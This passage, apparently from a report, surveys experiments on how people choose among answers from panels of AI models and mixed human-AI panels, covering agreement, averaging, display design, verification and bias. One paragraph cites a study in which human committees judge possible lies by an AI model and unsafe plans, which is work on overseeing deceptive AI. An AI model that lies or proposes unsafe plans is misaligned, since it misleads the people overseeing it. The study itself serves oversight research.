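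Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement was uninformative here, and with many real panels they would be right to give it some weight. I is more worrying that they didn't use the conflict, possibly because the combined verdict seemed to have settled it. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had no combined verdict, and they did become more cautious when advisers disagreed. If the combined verdict is the reason, a product that displays a finished answer above a table of disagreements may lead people to ignore the table.

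Even in the best version, which showed all three verdicts with explanations, people were right 66.9 percent of the time. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every combined verdict. Across the experiment, people rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent.

### Second opinions

A person can also consult one model first and bring in another only as a check. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this with people judging the sentiment of texts with an AI model's help. When a second opinion always accompanied the model's recommendation, overreliance fell but underreliance rose. In Mishra and colleagues' summary, people relied less on the model when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the model was right.

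In a further experiment, 336 people could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Compared with similar people who had no second opinions, those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice and didn't reject more right advice. This happened only when the second opinion agreed with the model relatively often, perhaps because a disagreement is a more useful warning when it is rare. The result is less reliable than a comparison of whole groups, because people who ask for second opinions may differ from those who don't.

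*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) reports an experiment in which 178 people decided whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The main model was right on 12 of the 20 reviews. Some participants saw only its prediction and the words in the review that supported it, while others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and supporting words.

Participants who saw the second model's case agreed less often with the main model's wrong predictions, but they were not significantly more accurate overall, so they must also have rejected more of its right predictions. For example, if seeing the second model's case led people to reject one more of the eight wrong predictions and their total score stayed the same, they must also have rejected one more of the 12 right ones.

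The two models disagreed on every review in the test, so participants couldn't use the disagreement to decide which model to believe. The highlighted words were also weak evidence, and a few participants said they followed whichever model highlighted more text. Reingold and colleagues also tried showing participants the main model's own evidence for and against its prediction. This reduced overreliance less than a second model's dissent did, so the dissent probably did more than give people extra information to read.

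Repeated answers from one model can also work as second opinions. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages by ChatGPT, and answered again. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which was the right answer, and others named Germany.

Of the 19 people who started with the right answer, the United Kingdom, and read only passages that named Germany, 18 gave it up. When one of the three passages supported their answer, 11 of 16 gave it up. Conflicting passages also made people less willing to accept the right answer. When all three passages named the United Kingdom, 36 of the 38 people who had started with another answer switched to it. When only two of the three named it, 27 of 38 switched.

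Lee and colleagues also found that people who read two conflicting passages understood the material better when the analysis adjusted for how many passages were correct. They found no significant benefit from conflict among three passages. Without that adjustment, comprehension was about the same whether or not the passages conflicted. The experiment also covered only one question, so it is weak evidence for preferring two answers to three.

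### Choosing when averaging would do better

When the answers are numbers, a person can average them instead of picking one. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, observed that people who learn someone else's estimate mostly either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Which strategy works better depends on how often the person can identify the better estimator, how far the two differ in accuracy, and how much their information overlaps.

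Suppose two models estimate the tenant's moving costs without bias. The typical error is £100 for the better model and either £150 or £300 for the other. The last column shows how often the tenant must pick the better model to do as well as they would by averaging the two estimates.

| Typical errors | Error correlation ρ | Expected squared error of the average | Required rate of picking the better model |
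|---|---|---|---|
| £100 and £150 | 0 | 8,125 | Impossible |
| £100 and £150 | 0.5 | 11,875 | 85% |
| £100 and £300 | 0 | 25,000 | 81% |
| £100 and £300 | 0.5 | 32,500 | 72% |

The better model alone has an expected squared error of 10,000, so in the first row averaging does better than even always picking that model. Choosing becomes more attractive as the models' errors become more alike or their accuracies differ more. A tenant who can also tell which estimate is closer in a particular case, for example because one includes the cost of parking permits, may do better by choosing than the table suggests.

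People average too rarely. According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding in this field is that people give others' estimates too little weight. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for other people's. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental Aggregation Strategies Depend on Whether the Self Is Involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates by others. Neither better access to their own reasons nor a belief in their own superiority fully explained the difference.

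*The Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking* notes that picking the best judge, or a few of the best, can beat a simple average if there is enough data to identify them reliably. A user without test results for similar questions has little basis for picking the best models.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) proposes averaging the estimates of a small group of the most accurate judges. In its four studies, this method did at least as well as averaging the whole crowd under a wide range of conditions. The method also appealed to people, who are otherwise reluctant to use averages and prefer to follow an expert. A program could compute the average and include the person's own estimate.

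### Ways to lay out the answers

A panel's designer can ask people to write down their own answer before they see the models' answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used a procedure with several steps, typically with the person answering first, only four showed people the advice before they gave any answer, and some used both procedures. Answering first lets researchers see what the advice changed, but people usually don't do it when they ask a chatbot a question, so much of the evidence comes from an unusual situation.

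A person who answers a question before reading the models' answers may cling to their own view, as in group discussions. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others*, people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Those who couldn't form their own estimate beforehand were more accurate than those who could. This applies most clearly to numerical estimates by people with no special knowledge, so a tenant who has already found the posting clause should not set that knowledge aside.

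Agreement influenced participants whether or not they answered before seeing the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, while Mishra's saw the advice before giving their only answer.

If the display shows all the answers in full, their order can matter. Lee's participants had lower comprehension scores when the first passage was wrong. A designer could randomize the order so that no model always has the advantage of coming first. Tsuchiya and Baba showed the advisers one at a time and required people to identify the features each had mentioned, so their participants probably read more carefully than people using an ordinary side-by-side display would.

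A table of differences, like the one in Perplexity's Model Council, could make the disputed points easier to find. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend arranging the advisers' reasons for comparison and highlighting minority views, but they tested neither idea. Mishra's display of separate verdicts was a simple version of such a table, and people didn't use the conflicts it showed. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining why the verdicts conflict instead of giving a separate case for each, or showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. Those ideas also need testing, and the second has the drawback that users would soon learn that an ordinary-looking answer means the verdicts agreed.

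Summaries take less effort to read. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that models could debate first and then give the user a structured list of pros and cons, but they warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase overreliance. The user also can't choose an answer that the summary leaves out. Summarising may therefore raise c in the formula, but it lowers the share of questions on which the user is shown a right answer. None of these experiments compared a summary or a detailed table of differences with a plain list of the same answers, so it is unclear which format helps people choose best.

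A bare count, such as "two of three models say Germany", is the easiest display to read but also to misread. One of Lee's participants wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." The two passages were paraphrases of the same text, so the second added no evidence. Mishra's condition without explanations came closest to testing a count, since people saw only the verdicts. Their accuracy was 63.1 percent with all three verdicts and 61.8 percent with the combined verdict alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

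### What a person needs to check an answer

In most of these experiments, people could not verify the advice. They could not confirm from a profile whether a defendant would reoffend, and Lee's participants were not allowed to look anything up. Participants therefore had to judge answers by agreement, prior beliefs or style. Some of Lee's participants said they had chosen the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

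Explanations help when people can test the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a model that was right 60 percent of the time.

| Help shown to participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
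| Answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

When people saw the language model's explanations, they accepted 89.2 percent of its right answers and recovered from just under half (47.5 percent) of its wrong ones. This made them more accurate than the model alone, which Mishra's participants never were.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents. They received the full document, a few passages retrieved by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster than the full document did, with comparable quality. The explanation also sped up the work, but people trusted it too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

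A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check the explanation for mistakes. An explanation of what a document says is another claim, which the reader can check only by opening the document.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of answers prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues report that inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers in particular.

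The most useful display for the tenant would therefore put each date next to the lease wording that supports it. The tenant could then check the dates in a minute, no matter how many models had found the posting clause. If the models had written only "25 April, because of postal delays" and "30 April, as the lease requires", the tenant would have to search the whole lease or guess.

Checking is much harder when the answer is a long mathematical proof or a research paper. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases in which AI systems produce more candidate solutions than experts can read. Its program, OSVerify, proposes specific errors in a candidate and then checks repeatedly whether each error is real. It is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while limiting how many valid ones it rejects. In published papers,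 it found errors that the original authors confirmed. It also helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a branch of mathematics that connects number theory with other fields.

A similar filter could help someone choosing among a panel's answers, though it would somewhat lower the oracle accuracy. Suppose the filter removes every right answer on 5 percent of the questions that had one. To benefit, someone who previously picked a right answer on 80 percent of the questions that had one would need to do so on more than 84 percent (0.80/0.95) of the questions that still have one. Removing a few obviously bad answers may not achieve that, since a person could have ignored those anyway, so the filter has to remove the wrong answers that people find convincing.

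## Whether mixed panels reduce bias, and what human contributors add

Adding a member to a panel offsets a bias only if the new member doesn't share it. Models can share prejudices as easily as they share wrong answers to exam questions, so a mixed panel of people and models seems a natural remedy. Experiments with news headlines and medical cases support the idea, but in both, a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to choose among them.

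### One model's bias and everyone's

Suppose three models score a rental application from 0 to 100, and the applicant's finances justify a 70. Some models take off about 20 points because the applicant has a foreign name.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C is biased | 71 | 69 | 49 | 63 | 69 |
| A and C have opposite biases | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
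| All three share the bias | 51 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If only C is biased, averaging its score with the other two removes most of the bias, and the 20-point gap gives the landlord a reason to check C's score. If all three share the bias, the average is as wrong as each model's score. The scores also lie within two points of one another, which makes the biased result look more authoritative than a single model's score would.

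A lone outlier may be the only unbiased member. If the finances justified a score of only 50, the scores 71, 69 and 49 would mean that A and B shared a bias and C was right. The landlord can learn more by submitting the same application again under a different name. If all three models give about 50 under the first name and about 70 under the second, they share a bias, even though they agreed both times.

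### Questions with no right answer

Contested value questions may have no correct answer for an average to approach. Suppose three models rate a proposed rent cap at 3, 5 and 8 out of 10. Their average, 5.3, isn't more accurate than 3 or 8. Two people can agree about every effect of the cap and still rate it differently, because one cares more about current tenants and the other about people still looking for a flat.

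Showing the range is also useful here because the reader can see which positions are available and what each one depends on. Accuracy still matters for the factual parts, such as how a cap would affect new building, and a panel can combine its answers to those parts separately.

If two of three models favour the cap, that does not show how many people favour it. The range can also leave out positions that many people hold, as when the models share a slant and answer 7, 7 and 8. Human contributors can supply those positions, which makes the range more complete but does not make the average more correct.

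### Headlines with the groups swapped

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested mixed panels on a task with right answers. They used material from an earlier experiment with people, which consisted of genuine news headlines and altered copies that swapped men with women, young with old, or White people with African Americans. In one altered copy, for example, women were more likely than men to feel better off, the reverse of the original headline. Eighteen models rated how likely each headline was to be true on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to values from 0 to 1.

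Their measure of bias is

Δ = average rating of good news about one group − average rating of good news about its counterpart

They calculated Δ separately for genuine and altered headlines. If a model gives genuine good news about White people an average score of 0.70 and genuine good news about African Americans 0.46, Δ is +0.24. A model that recognised every genuine headline would score both sets 1, so Δ would be zero. Swapping the groups turns a genuine headline into an altered one, so the two sets contain different stories, and Δ may partly reflect how plausible those stories are.

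The average person judged 55.0 percent of the headlines correctly, and all 18 models did better, scoring between 55.4 and 72.1 percent. But on genuine headlines about ethnicity, every model had a positive Δ, from +0.06 to +0.33, compared with +0.17 for the average person. High accuracy did not guarantee a small Δ, since the second most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a Δ of +0.32.

Simply averaging the models left bias the same size by Abels and Lenaerts' own measure, Δ, although they warn that it can make bias worse. Δ is a difference between averages, so averaging the models' ratings also averages their Δ values, which gives +0.24 here. Averaging did remove random variation. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models had a statistically significant bias, but the models' average had a significant one of −0.11, in favour of women.

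Voting can increase a panel's bias, just as voting over one model's samples makes an error more frequent when most samples contain it.

### What the people and the weights contributed

To compare how often panel members were right and wrong on the same headlines, Abels and Lenaerts used a measure called Q. It is zero for independent members and 1 for members who never complement each other. Suppose two models are both right on 52 of 100 headlines, both wrong on 28, and split the other 20 evenly. Then

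Q = (52 × 28 − 10 × 10)/(52 × 28 + 10 × 10) = 0.87

If two people are both right on 35 of 100 items, both wrong on 25, and each the only one right on 20, their Q is 0.37. This invented example is close to the real average among people, which was 0.387. The average was 0.855 among models and 0.548 in mixed panels.

The researchers then compared a simple average with a locally weighted one, which gives each member a separate weight for each headline topic (age, ethnicity and gender). They learned the weights from headlines with known answers and tested them on others. The table shows the results for panels of eight, with Δ for genuine headlines about ethnicity. The "strong" models are those with the highest scores on the MMLU exam questions.

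| Panel | Accuracy, simple average | Δ | Accuracy, local weights | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 65.2% | +0.24 | 70.1% | +0.14 |
| Strong models | 65.4% | +0.24 | 75.2% | +0.11 |
| People | 61.1% | +0.17 | 74.9% | +0.08 |
| People and random models | 64.1% | +0.21 | 77.7% | +0.05 |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | +0.23 | 81.3% | +0.04 |

Mixed panels with local weights, which adapt to the subject of the headline, did best on both accuracy and Δ. Without weights, adding people to a simple average of strong models lowered Δ only from +0.24 to +0.23. Fixed weights, which are the same for every kind of headline, gave that mixed panel an accuracy of 77.2 percent and a Δ of +0.13. Local weights improved on both figures, so adapting the weights to the subject also helped.

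Weighting can do less to reduce bias when every member leans the same way. If the weights are positive and sum to one, no combination of the 18 models can have a Δ below +0.06, the lowest value among them. People differed more from one another, so the formula was more likely to find members whose errors offset the models' errors.

The formula optimized for accuracy, and the bias fell along with the errors. It therefore needs an answer key and a record of each member's earlier answers, and it can't correct a slant on a value question. The experiment covered only one set of headlines, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

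### Physicians and models on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, studied questions with thousands of possible answers. They used 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) for up to five diagnoses per case.

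A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis on a member's list by dividing the member's weight by the diagnosis's rank, and added up each diagnosis's scores across all the lists. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists only gout. Model A, with a weight of 1.5, lists a joint infection and then gout. Model B, with a weight of 1.2, lists Lyme disease, arthritis and then gout. Gout scores 1 + 1.5/2 + 1.2/3 = 2.15, the infection 1.5 and Lyme disease 1.2. Gout wins although neither model put it first, because each wrong answer appears on only one list.

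The weights came from one fifth of the cases, and the researchers tested them on the rest. Every member started with a weight of 1. When a member of a panel of n got a training case right, its weight rose by the share of members who had got it wrong:

increase = (n − number right)/n

The rule rewards members for being right where others fail. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a member of a panel of five who alone is right gains 0.8, while nobody gains anything if all five are right. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

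Mixed panels generally beat both physicians alone and models alone. Adding one physician improved every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The gain was smallest for the best model.

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed it, individual physicians listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, and groups of five physicians listed it 55 to 65 percent of the time. Physicians could therefore make up for some of the models' misses. But their errors weren't independent of the models' errors, since physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases and did worse on the cases that a model missed.

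Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones. They regard the measured gains as an upper limit on the gains to expect in a clinic.

### Whether people still add something

Models have become much better at diagnosis since then. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (KIOS, 2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model, using only the text of the patients' records, outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

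These comparisons imply that a physician has fewer model errors to correct, but they don't show whether the physician could still correct them. That depends on how often the physician is right when the model is wrong. If a model misses 40 percent of diagnoses and a physician gets a third of those right, the physician can add at most about 13 percentage points. At the same rate, the physician can add at most about 3 points if the model misses only 10 percent.

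The best recent evidence on this comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as factual questions, possible lies by an AI model and plans that might be unsafe. Committees of three people, working without AI help, were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The committees were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so a person was a more useful partner for either model than the other model was.

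So people can still contribute, at least on items like these. The researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70 percent, so the results don't show how much people add on ordinary questions. Some of the human successes were probably luck, because when the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", someone who guesses will often be right where the model is wrong.

Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Sonnet would have scored 78.0 percent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73 percent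 of the time, while the committees' level of agreement was higher for the right one only 64 percent of the time.

A similar method worked better on a single fact-checking task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), practised raters working alone were right 82.7 percent of the time. Using confidence to choose between their answers and the model's raised accuracy to 90.3 percent, higher than either the raters or the model achieved alone.

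Even where people's errors differ from a model's, a growing gap in accuracy shrinks their contribution. Suppose a model and a person both give unbiased estimates, the person's typical error is k times the model's, and their error correlation is ρ. The best weight for the person's estimate is

(1 − ρk)/(1 + k² − 2ρk)

or zero if ρk is 1 or more. The table uses a correlation of 0.4 and gives the expected squared error as a percentage of the model's own.

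| Person's typical error | Simple average | Best weighted average | Person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 1.5 times the model's | 111% | 92% | 20% |
| Twice the model's | 165% | 99% | 6% |
| Three times the model's | 310% | 100% | 0% |

A simple average is worse than the model alone when the person's errors are 50 percent larger than the model's. Choosing the weights well prevents this loss, but by the third row, including the person removes only about 1 percent of the error. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that a person can guarantee an improvement when the person's errors are negatively correlated with the AI's. The correlation was positive in the data from Shi and colleagues.

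*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a loss of this kind in forecasts of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone, and so did every larger group the researchers tried.

### A formula that pools and a person who picks

The physicians and headline raters in the two 2025 studies answered without seeing the models' answers. A formula then weighted each answer, regardless of whether the person who gave it would have defended it against five models. Someone who reads a panel's answers before forming a view may never produce the independent answer that made the mixed panels effective.

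In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, some people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Committees of these people were right on only 20.6 percent of the items Sonnet got wrong by itself, compared with 36.7 percent for unaided committees. They did better than unaided committees where Sonnet was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On two of the tasks, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11 and 16 percent of the time. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the difference.

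People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two designs using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten data sets. In one design, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The second design was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table shows how often each design reached the right answer after a disagreement.

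| Disagreement | Person decides after seeing advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

The people who received advice mostly kept their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but it was right in 77 percent of cases. The tie-break design also used a second person's judgement in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so independence may not explain the whole gain.

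With two possible answers, the tie-break design gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI. If each person is right with probability h, and all three judge independently, it beats the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is below

h²/[h² + (1 − h)²]

Two people who agree will overrule the AI too often if its accuracy is above a certain limit. That limit is 84.5 percent when each person is right 70 percent of the time, and 94.1 percent when each is right 80 percent of the time.

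According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone outperforms combinations of people and AI when it is consistently better than people, and that physicians who correct it are likely to make the results worse. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay involved because health care is delivered to people. The two positions partly address different questions, since a patient may want a physician to take responsibility even if the physician doesn't improve the diagnosis. A formula that combines the physician's answer with the AI's could also give the physician's a small weight, whereas physicians with the final say find it hard to discount their own answers.

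The tenant can copy part of the tie-break design by reading the lease and writing down a date before opening the models' answers. If the dates differ, a friend who has seen neither date can read the lease too.
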